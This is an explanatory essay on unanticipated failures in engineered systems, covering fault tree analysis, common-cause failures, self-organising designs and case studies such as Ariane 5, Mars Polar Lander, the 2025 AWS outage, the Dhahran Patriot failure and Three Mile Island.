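# Unanticipated failures in engineered systems and the safety of self-organising designs

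## Specified, adaptive and self-organising designs

Safety engineering is the practice of finding and preventing the ways a system could cause harm, preferably before anyone uses it. Engineers usually write down what the system must do, build the parts and check them against that specification, and search in advance for ways things could go wrong. Designs made this way, such as those of airliners and power stations, are called specified designs. They still have unanticipated failures, which happen in ways that were missing from the analysis used to approve the system. Some of these are interaction failures, in which each part meets its own requirements but the parts affect one another in ways that harm the whole system.

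Some designers have proposed systems in which order arises from many local adjustments, without a central plan. They expect these systems to fail more gently than centrally planned ones. Many engineers trust them less, because they find it hard to derive or certify what such systems will do.

### How engineers foresee failure

Hazard analysis, the search for possible harm before a system is used, needs a specification, because a part fails only when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do. Engineers usually reason from failure rather than success. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA guide (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), gives the practical reason that people agree more easily about failure. Buyers may disagree about whether an aircraft that flies lower and slower than they hoped is a success, but they would all call a crash a failure.

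In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each part's failure modes (the particular ways it can stop doing what the design requires) and works out how each would affect the whole system. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure of either amplifier brought down the system, the chance of losing it would be about 2 in 1,000. But 90% of the failures are open circuits, which do no harm while the other amplifier still carries the signal. Another 5% are short circuits, which always bring the system down. The last 5% cover 28 assorted modes, and the analyst cautiously counts all of them as fatal. Only one failure in ten is therefore counted as fatal to the system, and the estimate falls to 2 in 10,000.

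That table lists failures one at a time, so it has no row for both amplifiers failing open together, which would also stop the signal. To analyse combinations, engineers draw a fault tree, which starts with a single unwanted event at the top. The analyst finds the immediate causes of that event and joins them with an OR gate if any one is enough, or an AND gate if all must occur. The analyst then does the same for each cause, working downward until every branch ends in failures for which data exist.

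Fault tree analysis depends on tracing causes in small steps. Suppose a signal should pass through unit D to unit E, and nothing reaches E. The immediate cause is that D gives no output. An analyst who jumps straight to "D received no input" overlooks the possibility that D itself broke. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn against building a tree by combining FMEA tables, because the tables do not show how the causes relate to one another. An FMEA is better used to check whether a tree built from the top down has left something out.

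A cooling system might have two pumps, either of which can do the whole job. Each fails with probability 1 in 1,000 per mission. The top event is "no coolant flows", and beneath it an AND gate joins "pump A fails" to "pump B fails". If the failures are independent, so that one pump's failure makes the other's no more likely, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Suppose instead that a tenth of pump failures come from a cause that disables both pumps. The tree then needs a second branch for this shared cause, joined to the first by an OR gate. The new branch has a probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The probability that both pumps fail independently falls slightly, to 0.0009 × 0.0009, which is less than 1 in a million and hardly affects the total. The system therefore fails about 1 time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as the first calculation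 predicted.

A third identical pump would not help much. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of losing them all to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables all three, the chance stays near 1 in 10,000. Stamatelatos and colleagues calculate a milder case, with three parts and a shared cause behind only 1% of failures, and the risk is still 10,000 times higher than independence implies. They have mundane causes in mind, such as a design flaw common to every copy, contamination, or check valves that someone installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards.

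Engineers call the fraction of failures that have a shared cause the beta factor, and estimate it from records of past failures. It partly accounts for shared causes that the analyst has not listed individually. But it only covers parts that the analyst already suspects could fail together, and an estimate from old equipment applies to new equipment only to the extent that the two are similar.

A fault tree covers only the faults that its analyst judged realistic, as Stamatelatos and colleagues say, and its probabilities apply only to those faults. Some omissions are deliberate. Analysts generally leave out "errors of commission", in which an operator does something unexpected and harmful, because they cannot list everything a person might do. They also cut feedback loops. If a controller depends on an engine's signal and the engine depends on the controller's, a naive tree would list the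 controller's failure as a cause of itself, so the analyst keeps only the internal faults of each. The tree therefore omits the case in which the controller and engine both work as built but drive each other into oscillation, unless someone thought to add it.

These analyses are still worth doing. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of taking astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home. The result discouraged NASA, which relied mainly on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to quantified analysis sooner, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that such analyses have repeatedly found weaknesses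 that some of the best safety experts had missed. A careful person can find a lot by looking systematically, but the analysis leaves out any failure that this search misses.

### Emergent, self-organising, adaptive and learned

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that arises from how its parts interact and that no part has alone. Many writers add that it must be surprising. Ferris, in *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge*, objects that what counts as emergent would then change with what people already know. If one team assembled some components and found an unexpected effect, the effect would be emergent, but it would no longer count as emergent when a second team, knowing about it, built the identical system. Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, also reject surprise as a test. One of their ordinary examples is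 computer memory, which arises when logic gates that cannot store anything individually are connected in feedback loops.

By this definition, emergence occurs throughout specified designs. Ferris even considers it the purpose of all engineering, since nobody would assemble components that could already do the job separately. Designers may want an emergent property and check for it, or they may discover it after an accident.

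Emergence can also be measured. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (Harwell and Gini, 2020) compares a swarm, a large group of simple robots that coordinate without a leader, with the same number of robots working independently. Emergence is present when the swarm performs better. In the paper's illustration, that happens only with 50 or more robots.

Self-organisation is harder to define. In a self-organising design, local rules produce the order of the whole, with no central plan or controller. Ants form trails in a similar way, by laying scent and following the scent of others. Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, contrasts such systems with centralised ones, where a few elements control the rest, and with merely distributed ones, where elements divide up a task and don't need to interact. But Gershenson declines to give a strict definition, and treats self-organisation as a way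 of describing a system, useful for connecting the behaviour of parts to a pattern in the whole. Whether the description fits can depend on how order is measured. A melting ice cream loses order in the physicist's sense, but could be called self-organising if order is measured by how pleasant it is to eat.

For an engineer the looseness matters less once the boundary of the system is explicit. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, require that a system acquire and maintain its structure without control from outside, though data may still come in. Their example is a computer that configures itself when someone plugs in a new device. If the user has to install the driver by hand, the computer has not organised itself. (Count the user as part of the system and it has, which is why one should fix the boundary first.)

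De Wolf and Holvoet also show that emergence and self-organisation can occur separately. The volume of a gas at rest emerges from the attraction and repulsion of its particles, but the gas is not self-organising because it is not becoming more ordered. Conversely, a group of software agents might elect a leader that holds a plan for the whole group. De Wolf and Holvoet count this group as self-organising but do not consider its behaviour emergent, because one agent holds the whole plan. The narrower engineering sense of self-organisation, which rules out a central controller, would exclude this group.

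An adaptive system changes its own parameters during use in response to what it measures. A thermostat also responds to measurements, but it is not adaptive because its rule stays the same. *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* quotes a 1996 definition in which a non-adaptive controller relies only on what its designers knew beforehand, while an adaptive one also uses information it gathers in operation. In the preface to their textbook on adaptive control, Landau, Lozano and colleagues likewise describe controllers that extract information from real data and tune themselves while running.

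An autopilot has gains, numbers that set how strongly it responds to a given error in, say, pitch. An aircraft handles differently at different speeds and heights, so engineers often prepare a schedule that lists the gains for each flight condition, and the autopilot looks up the right ones during flight. The gains change, but only as the engineers specified in advance. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, calls this a partial form of adaptation and keeps "truly adaptive" for controllers that learn or identify the aircraft's behaviour in flight. By the 1996 definition, which is stricter and clearer, the schedule is not adaptive at all. Even an autopilot that does adjust its own gains is not self-organising, because one controller makes all the adjustments.

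A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by its designers. The usual example is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple units joined by adjustable weights. A training procedure shows the network examples and changes the weights to reduce its errors. Gershenson notes that people have described certain networks as self-organising, but leaves open whether the description would be useful for large language models, the networks trained on text that run chatbots. There is some reason for doubt, because in the most common form of training, one procedure computes the whole network's error and uses it to work out how to change every weight. This looks more like central control than the self-organisation of ants. The weights also commonly stay fixed after training, in which case the network does not adapt in use.

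The table classifies six systems by these terms. It has no column for emergence because all six have emergent properties. Even the thermostat's steady room temperature is a property of the sensor, heater and room together.

| System | What designers write down | Adaptive? | Self-organising? | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The switching rule | No | No | No |
| Autopilot with preset gains | The control law and every gain | No: the gains follow a fixed schedule | No | No |
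| Autopilot that adjusts its own gains | The control law and the rule for adjusting it | Yes | No: one controller decides | No, unless it contains a trained network |
| Internet routing | The rules each router follows | Yes: routes change when links fail | Yes, within limits that operators set | No |
| Robot swarm | Usually the rules each robot follows | Often as a group, even where each robot's rules stay fixed | Yes | Sometimes |
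| Trained neural network | The layout of the network and the training procedure | Not if the weights stay fixed | Doubtful | Yes |

Every design in the table has something specified in writing, as the second column shows. Internet routers, for example, follow detailed protocols, and an engineer can test a router against its protocol much as one tests a pump. The designs differ in how much of the final behaviour the specification covers. The specification for a preset autopilot covers the response of the whole controller. For routing or a swarm, it generally covers only the individual part, and for a neural network it describes a procedure that will produce the behaviour.

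This makes hazard analysis harder. An analyst can easily put "part of the area left unsearched" at the top of a fault tree for a swarm of rescue robots. The next level is harder to fill in, because the immediate cause may be that several hundred robots, all in working order and following their rules, have drifted to the same corner. Gershenson argues that such interactions can generate information that was not present at the start, so the only way to learn what the system will do is to go through the steps.

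The same absence of a plan makes such designs attractive. De Wolf and Holvoet argue that when no part contains a representation of the whole system, no part can be a single point of failure, and the system should degrade gracefully, with performance falling in proportion to the damage instead of collapsing suddenly. They attribute this benefit to emergence under decentralised control, and a self-organising system that needs every one of its parts does not have it.

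This hope is in tension with a condition set out in *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a policy paper from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology: nobody can claim confidence in a complex system's safety without sufficiently understanding its emergent properties. A self-organising design makes that understanding harder to get, but specified designs do not reliably meet the condition either. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul expects unwanted emergent behaviour to become more common as software grows larger and more interconnected. This leaves open whether self-organising designs deserve more or less trust than specified ones.

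## Failures in which the parts worked as designed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the term "component interaction accidents" for interaction failures, in which every part meets its own requirements. She contrasts them with component failure accidents, in which one or more parts stop doing their job, as when a pump seizes.

The division depends on what counts as a failure. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson says a part fails when it doesn't meet its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. A system can therefore be reliable but unsafe, as in Leveson's example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Making a part more reliable can also make an accident worse. A stronger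 tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and so does more damage.

Engineers often duplicate parts so that a system survives when one breaks. Leveson argues that this does little to prevent accidents that arise from software, and that accidents caused by interactions between parts are becoming more common as designs grow too complex for anyone to think through. Her model, as described in *System safety* (2018), an essay on her work, covers these accidents as well as those caused by broken parts, and treats safety as a problem of control rather than reliability.

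The definition is tidy. Official accounts of real accidents fit it less neatly.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Less than 40 seconds into the flight, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a piece of software that the rocket did not need.

The Ariane 5 rocket used an inertial reference unit, containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer, to calculate its orientation and movement. It carried two units with identical hardware and software so that the main computer could switch to the second if the first failed. Their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

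Part of the inherited software aligned the unit before launch, while the rocket stood still. Its results are meaningless after liftoff. The Ariane 4 engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the team kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The alignment software therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of the flight.

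During that time it calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large to convert. The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this first, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later.

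The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the airflow tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

The engineers had found seven variables at risk of conversion errors and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or far from values that would cause an error. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against the Ariane 5 flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The Board said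 the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

The shutdown rule also made sense for the random hardware faults that the Ariane programme had planned for, because a working unit could take over from the faulty one. But both units ran the same code on the same flight. In the earlier example of two coolant pumps, a tenth of failures had a shared cause. With this fault, every failure did, so the backup gave no protection.

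By Leveson's definition, the reference unit did not fail, since it met its requirements. But it met them partly because they omitted the flight path. If the specification had included the trajectory data, the same code on the same flight would have counted as a component failure. This is a problem for counting accidents of each kind, because the count will depend on how well people wrote their specifications. It is less of a problem for prevention, because the label at least directs attention to the specification that needs correcting.

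### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and sent no signal after it arrived. It was designed not to send data during its descent, so investigators had to reconstruct the loss from the software and ground tests. In the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, names an early shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. The board could not rule out other causes but had little doubt about this one.

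The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor. The software read every sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row from any one leg as touchdown.

The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal. Since the readings came 10 milliseconds apart, a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always cover two of them, one shorter than 10 never would, and one in between might, depending on its timing. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a sister lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The longest signals lasted 26.5 milliseconds in the first run and 25 in the second, so the software would have registered a touchdown both times.

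The software was not supposed to use any of this until the radar sensed a height of 40 metres, and it did wait until then to act. But it stored the false touchdown in a variable and never cleared it. JPL sets out what would have followed at 40 metres:

1. The software checked the health of each sensor. One that read "touchdown" in mid-air had to be broken, and the software would ignore it.
2. The false signal had died away about a minute earlier, so every sensor passed.
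3. The software now had a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, and it shut down the engines.

The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second at that point and would have hit the ground at about 22. The planned landing speed was 2.4, according to Casani's *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000). One line of code to reset the variable would have prevented the crash, and engineers added it for the next lander.

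Leveson uses this case to introduce interaction accidents, arguing that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified. Casani, who chaired the review board, told Congress that the software was "not properly implemented". One sentence in the system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but engineers left it out when they carried those requirements over into the software specification. Leveson's description is therefore right about the software specification, which the code met, and Casani's is right about the system requirements, which it violated. The omitted sentence did not mention false signals from the legs, although these were among the things its writers wanted to guard against.

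A sensible precaution contributed to the failure. Sudden changes in processor workload had caused trouble on earlier missions, so the software was required to start reading the sensors well before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load steady. If it had started reading them at 40 metres, it would not have stored a false touchdown signal.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On Ariane 5, the backup unit failed in the same way as the primary unit. The backups at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, interfered with each other.

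DynamoDB is an AWS database on which many other services depend. Programs find it by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, turns the name into the addresses of machines that can take the traffic. Those machines change all the time, so AWS updates the directory automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two pieces of software that do this. The DNS Planner monitors the machines and continually issues plans for which of them should receive traffic and in what proportions. The DNS Enactor puts a plan into effect. AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate locations so that the loss of one would not stop the updates.

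The designers knew that Enactors might interfere with each other. Each update replaced an old plan with a new one in a single transaction, so that two Enactors could not leave a mixture of the two plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor also checked that it was newer than the last one applied. The Enactor then worked through a list of endpoints, the named entry points to the service, without repeating the check. When it finished, it deleted plans much older than its own.

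Late in the evening of 19 October 2025, Pacific time, this happened in the Northern Virginia region:

1. An Enactor, which may be called A, checked that its plan was the newer one and set to work, but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile issued many more plans. Enactor B picked up one of the latest and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
3. A finally reached DynamoDB's main endpoint and wrote its old plan over B's new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, and was now out of date.
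4. B began its clean-up, identified A's plan as many generations old, and deleted it. That plan was live, so every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from updating them, so people had to repair them by hand.

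A single Enactor working through one plan at a time could not have produced this sequence. The race was possible only because AWS had added redundant Enactors for resilience. A single Enactor would not necessarily have been safer, because it could have stopped and left the directory to go stale, and AWS gives no figures for comparing the two designs. An analyst who put "all three Enactors fail" under an AND gate in a fault tree would get a tiny probability. The outage would not contradict that estimate, because none of the three stopped working.

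Protection has also caused harm in older cases. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell one from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argues that some systems make such accidents inevitable. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. This accident differs from failures in which every part worked as designed, because it began with a part breaking.

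AWS calls the race condition a latent defect, which sounds more like a component failure. The DNS automation clearly failed if it is treated as one component, but it consists of a Planner and three Enactors that each carried out their steps as built. The classification therefore depends on how finely one divides the system and on what the specification contains.

Engineers had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but the outage went on for almost twelve more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a temporary record, called a lease, of which manager program is in charge of each physical server. The manager renews the lease by checking on the server every few minutes. These checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable, and EC2 will not start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease.

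When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before the managers could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager handles 100 requests a second and each request expires after a minute. If 60,000 arrive together, the first 6,000 succeed. The rest expire before the manager gets to them, and their replacements join the back of the same long queue, where they expire too. The manager stays busy but completes no more renewals, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

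AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected managers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28. The backlog then moved to the software that gives new machines their network settings. Some new machines went into service before their settings arrived, and automatic health checks rejected working equipment, removed it from service, and returned it when the next check succeeded. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal at 9:36. The race condition started the outage, but any other long loss of DynamoDB could have caused the same collapse.

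### Unanticipated by whom?

If the approval analysis missed a failure, it may be that nobody knew about it. It may also be that someone knew and did not pass it on, or that the people in charge heard about it and decided it was no cause for concern.

The AWS race condition comes closest to a hazard nobody knew about, as AWS mentions no earlier warning. The engineers had foreseen the general danger, since the transactions and the check existed to deal with it, but they had missed one order of events.

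The Ariane 5 programme had the trajectory data, and the engineers who left the variables unprotected knew they were relying on a limit, but nobody compared the two. The source code did not record why those variables had no protection, and the Inquiry Board thought the volume of documents had inadvertently hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

With Mars Polar Lander, people knew the missing fact but did not pass it on. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal from the legs. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensor, who would probably have known about the signal. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, which might have exposed the fault, but someone had wired the sensors from an incorrect drawing. The team fixed the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked,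 but did not unfold the legs again.

The lander is also an example of a known danger that people dismissed. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts, who drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software. Based on this description, which did not match how the software behaved, the experts had no remaining concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

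The hardest case to classify is the failure of a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The battery did not track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks, killing 28 American soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounding 97 people. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, explains the cause.

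The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move on after a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the batteries mostly stayed put, and faced missiles more than twice as fast as the original targets. Once the radar had spotted a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to calculate where to look next, and ignored everything outside that area. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. One tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimals, so the computer lost a little precision when it converted the count to a 24-bit number with a fractional part. The error grew in proportion to how long the system had been running.

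| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target would fall outside the window. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Army's Patriot office learned of the drift two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. According to the office's staff, the system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift is proportional to time, this happens after 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours. GAO found that officials had not used the data to calculate this limit. They had rewritten the software, and they released the corrected version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but didn't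 say how long that was because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

This failure was probably unanticipated at the time of the original design, since the designers expected the system to run for only a few hours at a time. By the middle of February it was no longer unanticipated, but "known and dismissed" is too harsh for officials who wrote a correction within five days. They did dismiss the chance that anyone was in danger in the meantime. They could have asked the crews in Saudi Arabia how long the batteries ran, and told them how long was too long. American commanders had also declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots, for fear that a recorder might cause an unexpected shutdown.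 The data came from the Israelis, who had used recorders.

A description of a failure as "unanticipated" should therefore say who did not anticipate it and when, and the remedy depends on the answer. A more thorough hazard analysis in the 1970s might have led to a better clock, but by late February 1991 the Patriot crews needed a message telling them that the system could miss its target after about 20 hours of continuous running.

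The Dhahran failure also fits poorly into Leveson's two categories. By her reasoning about the brakes, the clock did not fail, because nobody had designed it to run for 100 hours. But it is hard to find two parts that interacted badly, either. One calculation lost precision because people used the system in a way its designers had not assumed. The Ariane 5 failure also followed a change of use, and in both cases I think that change matters more than which label applies.

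### The hindsight objection

After an accident, the path to it looks obvious. The Ariane investigators started with the wreck and traced events back towards the first cause, so every fact they met was relevant. The engineers had to look for possible failures without knowing which one would happen. The Inquiry Board acknowledges that reviewers in a programme of that size deal successfully with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and that an error of this type is not easy to detect. Mars Polar Lander is an even better example. Its review board found several design weaknesses that could each have destroyed the mission, and Casani listed six other plausible causes of the loss, including a micrometeoroid strike on the heat shield. If investigators had judged one of those the most likely cause, the account would have described a different set of missed warnings and been just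 as persuasive.

Investigators may also look for a broken part because that is what their methods can find. Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, in *The Complexity of Failure*, criticise the habit of taking a system apart to find the broken layer or component, and mention an air crash for which nobody ever found the "eureka part". Leveson's idea of interaction failure avoids this mistake but is still prone to hindsight, since a bad interaction is also much easier to see once it has happened.

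The best reply is to ask what information people had at the time, and to insist on dated evidence. The Patriot officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit on 11 February with one line of arithmetic. The lander's reviewers had the right failure mode in their fault tree before the landing, and could have asked for a test instead of a description. The Ariane engineers had decided to include the real reference units in their full flight simulations, but reversed the decision in 1992 for reasons that the Inquiry Board considered technically valid. The objection partly holds in their case, because they had sound arguments on both sides and did not know which would matter. I see no such reply for the AWS race, because there is no record of a warning that anyone could have acted on.

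Another reply does not require anyone to have been at fault. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the most effective explanations of accidents go beyond blame and help engineers to learn. On this view, whether the Ariane team should have foreseen the overflow matters less than whether a general rule would have stopped it. The Inquiry Board proposed two rules that would have, neither specific to horizontal velocity. The first was that no software should run in flight unless the flight needs it, and the second was that a sensor should never stop sending its best estimate. Dulac and colleagues make the same argument with lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way the ship might sink.

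## Interactive complexity and tight coupling

General rules like the Ariane board's would not satisfy Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, summarises the argument:

1. Nothing that people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail now and then, so engineers add safeguards such as alarms and backups.
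2. Some systems have interactive complexity, which means that their parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see at the time. Occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.
3. Some systems also have tight coupling, a lack of slack, time or substitutes between parts. Trouble then spreads before the operators can work out what is happening.
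4. A system with both properties will therefore have such accidents sooner or later.

Perrow calls these system accidents, or normal accidents. They are normal because they come from the nature of the system, although they may be rare. They overlap with Leveson's interaction failures, but Perrow's accidents involve several failures at once, whereas Leveson's can happen when nothing has broken.

The conclusion is trivial if "sooner or later" can mean any length of time. Suppose each of 100 plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one is about 98%. If better engineering cuts the yearly chance per plant to 1 in 100,000, the 40-year chance falls to about 4%. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, quote earlier researchers who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes", since the accident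 may not be expected until long after the system is retired.

Perrow's argument therefore needs the stronger premise that care cannot reduce the rate far enough. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) find this premise in his treatment of safeguards. Each backup or alarm is another part that can interact with the rest, as the redundant Enactors did in the AWS outage, so efforts to make a complex system safer also make it more complex.

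### Perrow's grid

Perrow's complex systems have parts packed close together, feedback loops, connections that several subsystems share, and instruments that show conditions only indirectly. In linear systems the parts are separate and a fault is easy to trace. Tightly coupled processes cannot wait, and their steps have a fixed order. In loosely coupled ones, people can pause, reorder the work or find a substitute. The two properties can vary separately, which gives four combinations:

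| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam: a breach is easy to understand but impossible to isolate | Nuclear plant: failures combine in obscure ways and spread fast |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line: a fault halfway along is visible, and the work can wait | University: much happens that nobody planned, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher |

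Perrow wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign complex, tightly coupled systems, such as nuclear plants, if an accident could kill hundreds of people at once. Redesign can work because a system's complexity and coupling can change. The jet engine, for example, is more linear than the piston engine.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission outlines the sequence in the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, and the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* adds what the operators could see:

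1. At about 4 a.m., the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically.
2. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have revealed this.
3. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.
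4. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.
5. Emergency pumps began injecting water. The operators had no gauge for the water around the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. That level was high, and their training had taught them not to let the tank fill up. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

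The core was no longer covered by water, and more than half of it melted. People nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before, and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

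The case illustrates confusion under tight coupling well, but it is a weaker example of a failure nobody could foresee. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9% power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. It had sent none by the time of the accident, 13 months after the warning. *Three Mile Island* (GAO, 1980) reviewed eight investigations and found that the regulator had long known about many of the deficiencies but considered most of them unimportant.

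Perrow can reply that some of the accident did surprise the experts. Hot zirconium around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which burned or exploded inside the containment building within ten hours. During licensing, the utility and the regulator had agreed that even a much larger leak would not produce a significant amount of hydrogen for weeks. Perrow also objects that when investigators find conditions A and B at a damaged plant, they blame A and B without looking for other plants that had both and ran safely.

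The Kemeny Commission also concluded that an accident like this was "eventually inevitable", but only given the correctable problems it had found, which were poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, calls the industry's improvements to training and equipment useful but minor. They disagree about how much risk remains after the corrections, and one accident at an uncorrected plant cannot settle that.

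### Organisations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers thought Perrow too pessimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grid operators, and called them high-reliability organisations. If these organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems safely, Perrow is wrong. The researchers attributed the low accident rate to habits such as constantly watching for possible failures, learning from mistakes, having several people check the same thing, and letting workers on the spot decide in a crisis.

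Leveson and colleagues answer that most of the systems studied are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the contact between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when carriers can delay or divert a landing. Dulac and colleagues therefore think the evidence supports Perrow. They also note that La Porte's organisations claimed to know almost everything technical about their work, which rules out interactive complexity by definition.

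The research also has a selection problem. Researchers chose organisations with good records and studied their habits, which cannot establish that the same habits would make another organisation safe. The habits may still be worth having, since a plant that shared reports of its near misses would have been better prepared in 1979.

### Measuring complexity and coupling

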